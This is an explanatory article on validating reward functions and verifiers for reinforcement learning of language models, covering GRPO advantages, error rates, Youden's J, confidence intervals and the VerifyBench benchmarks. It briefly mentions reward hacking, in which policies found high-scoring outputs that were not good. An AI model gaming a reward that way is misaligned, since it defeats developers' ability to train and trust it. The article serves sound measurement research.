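# Validating a reward function by checking how well it separates correct from incorrect model outputs

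## What does it mean to validate a reward function?

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model, called the policy, to make high-scoring outputs more likely. For a language model, an output is one complete response to one prompt. A reward function, which may be a short program or a second model, gives each output a numerical score. That score is the only information training uses about what the developers want, so if the reward function scores wrong answers highly, the policy will drift towards wrong answers.

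Validating a reward function means testing it before using it, much as people test a spam filter or a medical test. Someone collects outputs already known to be correct or incorrect, scores them with the reward function, and counts how often its scores separate the two groups. Most of the evidence on how to do this comes from mathematics and programming, where people can establish correctness without relying on the reward function.

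### From verdict to training signal

This matters most in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name introduced in *Tulu 3* (Lambert et al., 2024). Developers of chat models had mostly relied on a learned reward model, a neural network trained to predict which responses people prefer. *Tulu 3* replaced it with a fixed checking function that gave a set reward (10 points in those runs, 1 in most later work) for a verifiably correct output and 0 for anything else. For school mathematics, the function extracted the last number in the output and compared it with a stored answer. A function that classifies outputs as correct or incorrect is called a verifier, and the stored answer is called the reference answer.

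*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) made this approach famous. Training on rule-based rewards, without human-written solutions, raised the model's score on a 2024 American mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model produced 16 outputs per question and 8,192 per batch. The rules had to score every output in a batch before the next round of updates, which left too many scores for people to check.

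The policy answers each question many times because the training algorithm works by comparison. That algorithm is usually Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), from Shao and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*. The older standard method trained a second network, about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and uses the average reward of the group, meaning all the outputs to the same question, as its yardstick. For a group of G outputs with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of output i is

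A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. Training raises the probability of outputs with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. Every token of an output, a token being a word or piece of a word, receives the same advantage. A verdict on the last line therefore reaches back over the whole chain of reasoning that led there.

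### Three kinds of reward function

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier error, groups verifiers by what they compare an output with.

Answer checkers compare a model's output with a reference answer. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, divides this into three steps. The program extracts a piece of text from the output, normalises it, and compares the result with the reference under some definition of equality. Extraction might mean taking the contents of a box that the prompt asked for. Normalisation strips spaces and rewrites some notations into a standard form. The comparison can be strict or lenient. One checker in Xin's audit tries an exact match of characters, then a numerical match within one part in ten thousand, then a symbolic comparison by computer algebra. Each step is a design decision that can go wrong in its own way.

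Some developers have changed the questions instead. Yu and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, found it hard to write rules that could parse every form of mathematical answer, so they built a training set with only integer answers. Where the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, a language model rewrote the question to ask for a + b + c.

Execution-based verifiers run the model's output. A program is rewarded if it passes a set of tests, and a formal proof is rewarded if a proof checker such as Lean accepts it. For programs, the tests replace the reference answer, so the verdict can be no more reliable than the tests.

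The remaining family is the model judge, a language model that checks whether the output agrees with the reference. It may be a general model prompted for the task or one trained specifically to verify. Developers have turned to judges mainly because they handle unexpected phrasing better, though they cost more to run and make errors of their own.

### The verdict intended and the verdict given

All three kinds are substitutes for a verifier that always returns the right verdict. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) calls this hypothetical verifier V* and the one used in training V. Developers use V because V* is too expensive or does not exist. Validation compares the two on a sample of outputs small enough for someone to determine the right verdicts by other means.

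A verifier can make two kinds of error. It can accept an incorrect output, which is a false positive, or reject a correct one, which is a false negative. The two error rates are the share of incorrect outputs it accepts and the share of correct outputs it rejects. Summary figures such as Youden's J combine these rates.

*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) labels each response correct or incorrect and counts how often the reward model's verdict matches the label. It uses single responses because a verifier in RLVR receives one response and a reference answer and must decide whether the response is correct. The paper points out that most earlier benchmarks for reward models instead present two responses to the same question and count how often the model scores the better one higher.

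The label depends on whether "correct" means only that the final answer is right or also that the reasoning is valid. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, note that a reward based only on the final answer treats a lucky guess the same as a rigorous proof. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *PRIME*, had experts annotate model responses to college-level science and engineering problems, and 16.98% of the responses reached the right answer through a flawed derivation. Accepting one of these responses is a false positive only if "correct" requires valid reasoning.

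The definition of correctness can greatly change a verifier's measured accuracy. Wang and colleagues compared the verdicts of CompassVerifier-32B, a model trained for verification, with both sets of expert labels. It agreed with 88.7% of the labels based only on the final answer and 73.3% of those that also required sound reasoning. The gap is probably narrower on ordinary outputs, since the benchmark keeps only responses on which another model judge gave inconsistent verdicts over eight attempts. An accuracy figure for a verifier means little unless its publisher says which definition the labels follow. Most work on mathematical verifiers defines correctness by the final answer alone.

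### One group of four outputs

A wrong verdict can enter training when a checker rejects a correct answer written in a different form. Suppose the reference answer is 1/2 and the policy produces four outputs, whose final answers are `\frac{1}{2}` (the same fraction in the typesetting language LaTeX), 0.5, 2 and 1/3. The first two are correct. A simple string checker that rewrites LaTeX fractions with a slash and then compares characters accepts the first but wrongly rejects 0.5, along with 2 and 1/3. A sound checker also accepts 0.5 because it recognises that 0.5 equals 1/2.

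| Final answer | Truly correct? | String checker: reward | String checker: advantage | Sound checker: reward | Sound checker: advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `\frac{1}{2}` | yes | 1 | +1.73 | 1 | +1 |
| 0.5 | yes | 0 | −0.58 | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | no | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1 |
| 1/3 | no | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1 |

With the string checker, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is about 0.43, so the accepted output gets an advantage of 0.75/0.43, or +1.73, and each of the others gets −0.25/0.43, or −0.58. Training therefore pushes the correct answer 0.5 down as much as the two wrong ones. Because the advantage applies to every token, it also pushes down the sound reasoning behind that answer, even though the checker rejected the answer only for its notation. The output that used a fraction gets a larger boost than it would under the sound checker, so the policy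 learns an unintended preference for fractions.

This problem is hard to detect from the size of the update. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that with rewards of 0 and 1, the GRPO update for one prompt is a direction multiplied by the group's standard deviation. The direction points from the average rejected output towards the average accepted one. If the verifier accepts k of G outputs, the multiplier is √(k(G − k))/G. Here the multiplier differs only modestly between the two checkers, at 0.43 with the string checker and 0.5 with the sound one. The harm comes from the change in direction, because the string checker includes a correct output in the rejected average.

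False negatives can also remove the signal altogether. If both correct outputs in the group give the answer as 0.5, the string checker returns 0, 0, 0, 0. Every reward then equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update. With a sound checker, the update would have reinforced the two correct outputs and discouraged the two incorrect ones. A group in which the checker accepts every output also contributes nothing. *DAPO* discards both kinds of group and samples new prompts until the batch is full. A prompt whose correct answers the checker rejects therefore looks the same in the training records as one that is too hard for the policy.

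Bay and Yearick also give the probability that a group of G outputs is unanimous as p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the chance that the verifier accepts any one output. For a prompt that the policy solves half the time, with groups of eight, a perfect verifier leaves fewer than 1% of groups unanimous. If the verifier recognises only one in five of the correct answers, and its mistakes fall at random, p drops from 0.5 to 0.1 and about 43% of the groups are unanimous and therefore wasted.

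### Why verifiers passed for exact

For some time developers treated verdicts of this kind as simply true, partly because learned reward models had a record of reward hacking, in which policies under heavy training found outputs that scored well without being good. *DeepSeek-R1* avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks for this reason and described rule-based checks as reliable. Srivastava and Aggarwal went further, arguing that a model cannot trick a compiler or a formal proof checker. Gupta and Joshi cite a 2025 paper by Cui and colleagues that called exact matching of answers unhackable. The rules were also cheap and needed no human annotators, and models trained on them improved sharply.

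However, the argument conflates being hard to fool with being correct. The string checker in the example will reject the answer 2 however confident the prose around it, but it will also wrongly reject 0.5 every time. Being hard to fool is a good reason to prefer rules to learned reward models, but it is not evidence that the rules correctly judge the answers a policy actually writes, which has to be measured separately.

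Validating a reward function means checking that it separates correct outputs from incorrect ones and that it doesn't penalize correct answers for trivial differences of format, such as a decimal in place of a fraction or a full stop after the number. A perfect verifier would pass both checks, but a test of separation can easily miss a problem with format. If every correct output in the test set writes one half as a fraction, the string checker separates the set perfectly, and its failure on decimals becomes visible only when the policy starts to use them.

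## Which numbers show how well it separates them?

Testing a verifier on labelled outputs produces four counts, which statisticians set out in a table called a confusion matrix.

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Output is correct | true positive (TP) | false negative (FN) |
| Output is incorrect | false positive (FP) | true negative (TN) |

Almost every published figure about a verifier is a ratio of these counts. The ratios differ mainly in their denominators, and using the wrong one can make a figure several times too large or too small.

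### The measures and their formulas

The next table applies the formulas to one verifier on three sets of 1,000 outputs. The verifier accepts 86% of the correct outputs and 1% of the incorrect ones in every set, and only the proportion of correct outputs changes. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports 86% as the average recall of rule-based checkers on mathematics. The 1% is an assumption, because the paper reports precision (above 99%) instead of a false-positive rate.

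| Measure | Formula | 100 correct, 900 incorrect | 400 correct, 600 incorrect | 800 correct, 200 incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate (recall) | TP / (TP + FN) | 86% | 86% | 86% |
| False-positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Youden's J | true-positive rate − false-positive rate | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 90.5% | 98.3% | 99.7% |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN) | 97.7% | 93.8% | 88.6% |
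| Correct share of rejections | FN / (FN + TN) | 1.5% | 8.6% | 36.1% |

The true-positive rate, the false-positive rate and J stay constant because each rate is calculated from one class of output. Precision, accuracy and the correct share of rejections combine both classes, so they depend on how often the policy is right as well as on the verifier.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) uses J to summarise a verifier in one number between −1 and 1. At 1 the verifier makes no mistakes. At 0 it accepts correct and incorrect outputs equally often, so its verdict carries no information, and below 0 it accepts incorrect outputs more often than correct ones. In the paper's simplified model of GRPO, training improves the policy if J is positive and makes it worse if J is negative.

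### Why accuracy misleads

If π is the share of outputs that are correct, then

accuracy = π × true-positive rate + (1 − π) × (1 − false-positive rate)

When the policy solves few problems, accuracy depends mostly on the second term. On the set with 100 correct outputs, a program that rejected everything would be 90% accurate, with a J of 0. Accuracy also shifts as the policy trains. In the table, it falls from 97.7% to 88.6% as correct outputs become more common, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would think the verifier was getting worse when only the policy had changed.

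The mix of correct and incorrect outputs can even change which of two reward functions is more accurate. The survey by Gupta and Joshi reports that AceMath-7B-RM, a learned reward model for mathematics, accepted 2.0% of incorrect outputs and rejected 39.2% of correct ones, while a language-model judge accepted 33.6% of incorrect outputs and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. These rates come from different test sets, so they don't show which is better. But if both held on a common set where one output in five was correct, the reward model would be 91% accurate and the judge 70%. If four in five were correct, the reward model would be 68% accurate and the judge 80%.

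J avoids this problem but hides which kind of error is more common. It is 0.59 for the reward model and 0.50 for the judge, which makes them look fairly similar, although one errs mostly by rejecting good work and the other by accepting bad work. J also weighs the two error rates equally, while a developer may be more concerned about one of them. Gupta and Joshi recommend that studies report either both error rates or J with an interval. Reporting both rates is better, because readers can calculate J from them but can't recover the rates from J alone.

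Precision has the same weakness as accuracy, and so does the F1 score. F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) and ignores true negatives. A program that accepted everything would have an F1 of 0.89 on the set with 800 correct outputs, but its J would again be 0.

Even the two error rates are averages over the test outputs, so an error confined to one rare format barely changes them. Egashira and colleagues point out that both rates can also change during training when errors depend on some property of the output, as the policy learns to avoid or trigger those errors.

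### Outputs without a verdict

The formulas so far assume that the verifier judges every output. Real checkers sometimes crash, time out or have no rule for a kind of answer. Coverage measures how often they return a verdict at all:

coverage = (accepted + rejected) / all outputs tested

If a test script records crashes as rejections, a checker that crashes on every incorrect answer gets a false-positive rate of zero without judging any of them. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin therefore kept crashes and timeouts separate from verdicts. In that audit, the checker that tries an exact, then a numerical, then a symbolic comparison returned a verdict on 87.3% of the correct answers and accepted all of those. Its recall is 100% over the correct answers it judged and 87.3% over all the correct answers. The lower figure is the relevant one if the training code gives a reward of 0 whenever the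 checker crashes, because a crash then has the same effect on a correct output's reward as a rejection.

Low coverage can also inflate a checker's measured accuracy, because the checker may be judging only the easy cases. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, compared several checkers with human labels on 5,556 outputs. A numerical comparison agreed with the labels on 98.2% of the outputs it judged, but it could judge only 30.9% of the sample because it can't handle intervals, sets or percentages. A string match that ignores spacing and some LaTeX differences judged every output and agreed with the labels on 89.5%. If missing verdicts count as failures, the numerical comparison was right on only about 30% of the sample. A fair comparison would score both checkers on the same outputs, which Xin leaves to future work.

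### The denominator of a false-negative figure

The last row of the table of measures most often causes trouble. With 400 correct and 600 incorrect outputs, the verifier rejects 56 correct ones. The false-negative rate is 14% (56 of the 400 correct outputs), not 8.6% (56 of the 650 rejected outputs). With 800 correct and 200 incorrect outputs, the verifier rejects 112 correct ones. The false-negative rate is still 14%, but correct outputs now make up 36% of the 310 rejections.

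Published data show the same effect. Huang and colleagues tested a checker from Hugging Face on outputs to problems from several datasets. It missed about 5% of the correct outputs on MATH, a set of competition problems, and about 12% on the harder Skywork-OR1 set. They also ran a baseline that guessed at random which of the rejected outputs were correct. The precision of random guessing roughly equals the share of rejected outputs that were correct, and it was 0.24 for MATH and 0.18 for Skywork-OR1. The checker's false-negative rate is therefore clearly higher on Skywork-OR1, but the share of its rejections that are mistaken is apparently higher on MATH. This happens because more of the MATH outputs were correct to begin with, so there were fewer incorrect ones for the checker to reject.

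The best-known figure of this kind comes from *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025), which re-examined 226,000 outputs that a rule-based checker had rejected and found that 87,000 of them (38.5%) were correct. The introduction correctly describes this as a share of the responses marked incorrect, but the abstract reports false negatives in "over 38% of model-generated responses", which makes all outputs the denominator.

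The 38.5% is much higher than the false-negative rate, which is the share of correct outputs that the checker rejected. Xu and colleagues generated four outputs for each of more than 250,000 problems, or about a million in all, so the 87,000 false negatives were roughly 9% of the total. If the checker correctly accepted every output outside the 226,000 it rejected, the false-negative rate would be only about 10%. The true rate is probably somewhat higher, because the 226,000 leave out any output that failed to put its answer in a box. The same paper reports that false negatives averaged 20% of outputs during training, but that figure is a share of all outputs, so it isn't comparable with the 38.5% either.

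In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin cites a 2025 paper by Cai and colleagues for "false-negative rates near 38%" on real model outputs. The number is so close to the one in *TinyV* that it probably has the same origin. Xin treats the audit's own rates, which are shares of correct answers, as a lower bound on the 38%. If the 38% is a share of rejections, that comparison is invalid, because a share of correct answers can be larger or smaller than a share of rejections. Gupta and Joshi quote the figure correctly, as the share of 226,000 rejected responses that were correct.

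### Labelling only a sample

To convert the share of rejected outputs that were correct into a false-negative rate, you also need to know how many outputs the verifier accepted and how many of those were correct. The same issue arises when people label separate samples of accepted and rejected outputs, as they often do to save effort.

Suppose a verifier accepts 3,000 of 10,000 outputs and rejects the other 7,000. Someone labels 100 outputs from each group and finds that 2 of the accepted ones are wrong and 10 of the rejected ones are correct.

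| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs in the pile | 3,000 | 7,000 |
| Labelled | 100 | 100 |
| Correct among the labelled | 98 | 10 |
| Estimated correct in the pile | 2,940 | 700 |
| Estimated incorrect in the pile | 60 | 6,300 |

Recall and the false-positive rate should be calculated from weighted counts, because each label from the accepted pile stands for 30 outputs and each label from the rejected pile stands for 70. With these weights, recall is 2,940/(2,940 + 700), or 80.8%, and the false-positive rate is 60/(60 + 6,300), or 0.94%. Pooling the 200 labels without weights gives a recall of 98/(98 + 10), or 90.7%, and a false-positive rate of 2/(2 + 90), or 2.2%. This overstates both rates because the sample contains too few rejected outputs relative to their share of all outputs.

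This problem is worse when the labelled sample consists mainly of difficult cases. Xin chose the 5,556 human-labelled outputs to cover each kind of answer and each pattern of agreement among the checkers. On that sample, an exact string match was 75.9% accurate, 13.6 points below a more forgiving string match. In the full collection of about 200,000 outputs, the exact match accepted 24.7% and the forgiving match 26.0%. Strings that match exactly also match after clean-up, so the two checkers disagree on only about 1.3% of all outputs, and their accuracies over the full collection can't differ by more than that. The sample helps show where each checker fails, but its raw accuracies exaggerate how much the choice between these two would matter in practice.

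### How sure the numbers are

Two hundred labels leave a good deal of doubt. The textbook 95% interval for a rate p̂ measured on n outputs is p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), but it behaves badly near 0 and 1, where verifier error rates usually lie. If a test finds no errors, the interval has zero width, as though the true rate were known to be exactly zero. The Wilson interval handles these cases better:

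(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. In the sampling example, the 10 correct outputs among 100 rejected ones give a Wilson interval of 5.5% to 17.4%. Applied to a pile of 7,000, that means between about 390 and 1,220 lost correct outputs. Recall could then lie anywhere from 71% to 88%, even if the estimate for the accepted pile were exact. The naive 90.7% falls outside that range.

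A test that finds no errors only puts an upper limit on the error rate. Xin recorded no false negatives among 573 rewrites of one kind, but the Wilson interval still allows a rate of up to 0.7%. The rule of three gives a quick estimate of this limit. If the true error rate is r, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent outputs is (1 − r)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when r is about 3/n. Finding no false positives among 300 incorrect outputs is therefore compatible with a false-positive rate of about 1%. At that rate, a training run that scores millions of incorrect outputs would wrongly reward tens of thousands of them.

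The n in these formulas is the size of the relevant class. A test set of 1,000 outputs that contains only 100 incorrect ones can bound the false-positive rate at no better than about 3%. Because J draws on both classes, its standard error combines the two:

√(TPR(1 − TPR)/n_correct + FPR(1 − FPR)/n_incorrect)

where TPR and FPR are the true- and false-positive rates. For the verifier tested on 400 correct and 600 incorrect outputs, J is 0.85 with a margin of about 0.035 either way. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from recall.

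### Several outputs to one prompt

All these intervals assume that each output is an independent test of the verifier, but outputs to the same prompt usually aren't independent. If the reference answer is an awkward expression, a verifier that rejects one correct output may well reject the next. Eight outputs to one prompt then provide much less information about the verifier than one output to each of eight prompts.

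Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation ρ. It is 0 when errors are no more alike within a prompt than across prompts, and 1 when the outputs to a prompt always share the same result. With k outputs per prompt, the design effect is

1 + (k − 1)ρ

and dividing the number of outputs by it gives the effective sample size. The October 2026 survey by Gupta and Joshi quotes an intraclass correlation of 0.53 across eight outputs. The design effect is then 1 + 7 × 0.53, or about 4.7, so 800 outputs from 100 prompts carry the information of about 170 independent ones. Every interval becomes a little more than twice as wide.

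The survey's figure of 0.53 comes from Xin's study of output groups, in which Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct produced eight outputs for each of 24,998 mathematics prompts. Xin estimated the correlation at 0.530, with a 95% interval of 0.500 to 0.560. Xin warns that differences between prompts could produce this number even if one mistake by the verifier does not make the next more likely. If a verifier never errs on half the prompts and errs at random on 70% of outputs to the other half, its errors are independent within any one prompt, yet the intraclass correlation over all prompts is 0.54. Xin did not separate this effect of prompt difficulty from true dependence, and Gupta and Joshi repeat the caveat.

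The caveat matters for theories of training that assume independent errors within a prompt. It matters much less for sample size, since a test with too many difficult prompts will be inaccurate whatever causes the clustering. A more relevant weakness for sample size is that Xin computed the 0.53 from the verdicts of rule-based checkers, without using the human labels. Some of what the study counts as verifier error may be the model's own mistakes, which also cluster by prompt.

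The correlation also varied widely with the kind of answer, from about zero for answers with a unit written in words to 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots. These values correspond to design effects from 1 to almost 6. In a smaller, unfinished run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the overall correlation was 0.66. A design effect of 4.7 is so a reasonable guess for planning a test, but the final analysis should use the test's own data. One way is to resample whole prompts, with all their outputs, many times and measure how much the result varies, as Xin did to get the interval around 0.530.

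Labelling one output for each of 800 prompts avoids the problem without extra labelling. But this test can't measure how well the verifier separates correct from incorrect outputs for the same prompt.

### Separation within a prompt

A J computed over the pooled test set compares outputs from different prompts, which GRPO never does directly. For a randomly chosen pair of one correct and one incorrect output, J is the chance that the verifier accepts only the correct one minus the chance that it accepts only the incorrect one. In a pooled test set, nearly all such pairs come from two different prompts.

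A verifier can therefore do well on the pooled test and be useless for training. Suppose there are 100 easy prompts, each with 7 correct outputs out of 8, and 100 hard prompts, each with 1 correct output out of 8. A verifier that has learned only to recognise easy prompts accepts every output on the easy prompts and rejects every output on the hard ones. It accepts 700 of the 800 correct outputs and 100 of the 800 incorrect ones, for a true-positive rate of 87.5%, a false-positive rate of 12.5% and a J of 0.75. But all eight rewards for each prompt are the same, so the policy learns nothing from them. The pooled J is based on 640,000 pairs of one correct and one incorrect output. Only 1,400 of those pairs come from a single prompt, and the verifier separates none of them.

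GRPO compares outputs to the same prompt, so one can measure the signal it can use by computing J for each prompt that has both correct and incorrect outputs, then averaging. In the earlier group of four outputs with the reference answer 1/2, the string checker accepted one of the two correct outputs and neither incorrect one, so J for that prompt is 0.5. J is undefined for prompts with only correct outputs, but verifier errors on them also do harm. If the verifier rejects three of eight correct outputs, GRPO makes those three less likely, whereas with a perfect verifier the group would have no effect on training.

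Unanimous groups are worth counting separately because pooled rates predict them poorly. The exact string match in Xin's study accepted 24.7% of outputs overall. If every prompt had that acceptance rate, about 10% of groups of eight would be unanimous, but the observed share was 67%. Much of the gap may come from very easy or very hard prompts, which would produce unanimous groups even under a perfect verifier. Comparing the verdicts with better labels isolates the verifier's contribution, as Xu and colleagues did for outputs from early in a training run. The rule-based checker found no correct output for 50% of the prompts, while language models acting as annotators found none for 35%. For the other 15% of prompts, the checker had rejected every correct output in the group.

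Two kinds of reward error can give the same average J over prompts but affect training differently. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained models to write short Python programs and deliberately corrupted 10% of the rewards, inverting the results for whole groups in some runs and for individual outputs in others. In pass/fail terms, J is 0.8 in both cases, whether pooled or averaged over prompts. With Qwen3 8B, the best validation score was 0.900 with clean rewards, 0.891 with inverted groups and 0.864 with inverted single outputs. GLM4 9B showed a similar gap, though the single-output results rest on only one or two runs per model. Inverting a whole group exactly reverses its advantages but leaves nine groups in ten untouched, while inverting single outputs distorts the comparison in many more groups. A plot of J for each prompt would show the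 difference. With inverted groups, J would be 1 for nine prompts in ten and −1 for the rest, while with inverted single outputs it would scatter broadly around 0.8.

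## How is a labelled set of correct and incorrect outputs built?

Every measure described so far needs outputs already labelled correct or incorrect. Labelling takes most of the effort, so it makes sense to start with a few controls that need no labels and can expose a broken verifier in minutes.

### Controls that need no labels

Each reference answer should pass when the verifier receives it as if the policy had written it. Xin cites a Hugging Face report that one standard evaluation program accepted only about 94% of its own reference answers. The reference answer should go inside the box or closing sentence that the prompt asks for, so that this check tests extraction as well as comparison.

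Some problems have no confirmed answer to test the checker on. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trains models to find mathematical counterexamples and checks them with a separate program for each theorem. Of the 3,506 training problems, 2,318 had a working checker but no confirmed counterexample. Where confirmed answers exist, running them through the checker also shows whether it is fast enough. On the held-out problems, the median check took 132 milliseconds and the slowest took 326.

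A reward function should reject an empty answer, a constant answer and an answer to another question. Model judges often accept empty answers. *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the first version of *From Accuracy to Robustness*, paired about 471 problems with worthless answers, including empty symbols such as a lone bracket. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model prompted to act as a judge, accepted 44.4% of the empty symbols, while xVerify-0.5B-I, a model trained specifically to verify answers, accepted 0.2%.

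A constant answer, such as 1 for every question, should pass only where the reference is 1, so it can catch programming errors. For example, if the extraction step finds nothing in either the output or the reference, a poorly written program may treat the two blanks as a match.

Giving each question another question's answer tests whether the verifier uses the reference at all. Some swapped answers will be right by coincidence, especially on multiple-choice questions, so pairs with equivalent references should be left out. Even then, a low acceptance rate is weak evidence of the false-positive rate in training, because swapped answers are usually far from the correct answer and a policy's real mistakes are often close to it. The same doubt applies to AceMath-7B-RM's 2.0% false-positive rate, because it comes from a test with artificially corrupted answers, as Gupta and Joshi note.

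### Choosing prompts and sampling outputs

The prompts should come from the pool that training will use, since a verifier can do well on one kind of question and badly on another. Huang and colleagues tested three rule-based checkers on WebInstruct-Verified, a dataset with more varied and less structured answers than the usual mathematics sets. Recall was 35%, 47% and 58%, compared with an average of 86% on mathematics. Precision stayed at 98% or above, so a developer who looked only at precision would have missed the low recall.

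The outputs should come from the policy and from both stronger and weaker models. The policy will improve during training, and a stronger model's outputs give some idea of what it will write later. This matters because better models' outputs can be harder to check. Huang and colleagues found that the Hugging Face checker's recall averaged about 92% on outputs from two models that reason at length, well below its recall on outputs from weaker models, probably because only the stronger models solve the problems with complicated answers. Weaker models are useful mainly for their variety of wrong answers.

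Stand-in models can't fully replace the policy, because its outputs may change during training in ways that no other model's do. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training, which requires labelling a second batch.

The wording of the prompt affects the outputs too. In *xVerify*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) collected 191,600 outputs from 19 models on 24 datasets, using eight kinds of prompt. The prompts differed in whether they included worked examples, asked for step-by-step reasoning or prescribed an answer format. A verifier meant for general use needs the full range of prompts, but a developer who has already settled on a training prompt needs only that one.

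The set should contain enough outputs of each answer type, including rare types such as intervals, which barely affect the overall error rates. The developer can sample a fixed number from each type, but must then weight the results by how often each type naturally occurs when calculating an overall rate.

### VerifyBench

For *VerifyBench*, Yan and colleagues gathered questions with reference answers from 41 sources in mathematics, logic and general reasoning. They used a language model, Llama-3.3-70B, to sort the questions by answer type, then drew 2,000 for each of four types: numbers, expressions, multiple choice and strings (answers in words). Twenty-two models then each answered all 8,000 questions once, producing 176,000 outputs.

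Llama-3.3-70B also provisionally labelled each output as correct or incorrect. For each question, the team sent human annotators two outputs that the model had marked correct and two that it had marked incorrect. At least two people labelled each item independently, and a more senior annotator settled disagreements. The team then cut the set to 250 questions per type, each with one correct and one incorrect output, for a total of 1,000 questions and 2,000 outputs.

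The annotators could see the provisional labels, which might have swayed them. Llama-3.3-70B later scored only 83.25% on the finished set, however, so they did overrule the model often. They could also skip items they were unsure about, which probably made the set a little easier to judge than real outputs.

The table gives accuracy in per cent for some of the verifiers tested. Math-verify is the rule-based checker from Hugging Face, CompassVerifier-32B is a model trained to verify, and the others are general models prompted as judges. The last column gives accuracy on a harder set described below.

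| Verifier | Numbers | Expressions | Multiple choice | Strings | Overall | Hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject everything | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 70.9 |
| math-verify | 85.6 | 75.6 | 55.0 | 51.6 | 66.95 | 76.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 88.8 | 77.8 | 88.4 | 78.0 | 83.25 | 54.7 |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 94.2 | 89.8 | 96.8 | 89.4 | 92.55 | 87.9 |
| GPT-4o | 94.8 | 90.2 | 96.8 | 90.8 | 93.15 | 72.6 |
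| Qwen3-32B | 97.6 | 94.0 | 99.0 | 92.6 | 95.8 | 71.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 98.0 | 94.8 | 99.2 | 91.4 | 95.85 | 87.9 |

Because half the outputs are correct, J is twice the accuracy minus one. For math-verify it is 0.71 on numbers and 0.03 on strings. If the checker accepted almost no wrong strings, as its record on mathematics suggests, it recognised only about 3% of the right ones. This weakness on strings is unsurprising in a program written to parse mathematics, but the overall figure of 66.95% does not show it. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern on their own test set, where math-verify was 86.7% accurate on mathematics but had an F1 score of zero on classification questions, meaning it accepted no correct answers.

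Pairing a correct and an incorrect output for each question also gives some measure of how well the reward function separates outputs for the same prompt. However, one pair per question, usually from two different models, only roughly resembles a GRPO group, which contains several outputs from one model.

### A hard set mined from disagreement

The best judges made so few errors on the standard set that it was hardly useful for ranking them. For VerifyBench-Hard, Yan and colleagues collected about 1.45 million outputs from 18 open models and ran five strong judges on them. They kept the outputs on which the judges split three to two, sampled 2,000 of these and gave them to annotators, this time without provisional labels. The final set has 1,000 outputs, 291 correct and 709 wrong. One wrong output is an alphabetical list of 17 words, though the question supplied 19.

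A program that rejected everything would therefore score 70.9%. Of the 21 general models tested as judges, 12 did worse.

| Judge | Accuracy on the hard set (%) | Helped select the items? |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 70.6 | no |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 65.4 | yes |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 62.4 | yes |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 61.4 | no |
| phi-4 | 56.6 | no |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 54.7 | yes |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 51.5 | no |
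| Llama-4-Scout | 48.5 | yes |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.2 | no |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 33.9 | no |
| gemma-3-1b | 33.7 | no |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 25.6 | no |

Qwen3-8B scored exactly 70.9%. The highest score was 87.9%, shared by gpt-oss-120b and CompassVerifier-32B. (The paper's text puts the best score at 72.4%, which its own results table contradicts.)

A judge with accuracy below 70.9% may still be useful. One that accepted 90% of the correct outputs and 60% of the wrong ones would be 54.6% accurate, about the same as Llama-3.3-70B, but its J would be 0.3, while a judge that can't tell correct outputs from wrong ones has a J of 0. Yan and colleagues report only accuracy, so we can't tell which of the weak judges are like this.

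The selection also lowers the scores of the five judges that took part in it. On a three-to-two split, at most three of them can be right, so their average accuracy on the selected verdicts cannot exceed 60%. When retested, they averaged 60.6%, presumably because judges do not always repeat their verdicts. Their scores reflect how the team chose the items more than how these judges compare with the others.

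Math-verify's 76% accuracy makes it look better than it is, for the opposite reason. A checker would get that score by rejecting all 709 wrong outputs and accepting 51 of the 291 correct ones. Like accuracies on any sample of difficult cases, these don't estimate how well a verifier will do in training.

### Judges' errors and labelling errors

Yan and colleagues divided the standard set into 18 finer types to see where judges make mistakes. GPT-4o was 94.8% accurate on numbers overall but 87.1% on answers with several values, and 90.2% on expressions overall but 78.1% on equations. Judges often rejected a list of values because its order differed from the reference, even where order didn't matter. They also rejected unsimplified expressions without checking whether they were equivalent to the reference.

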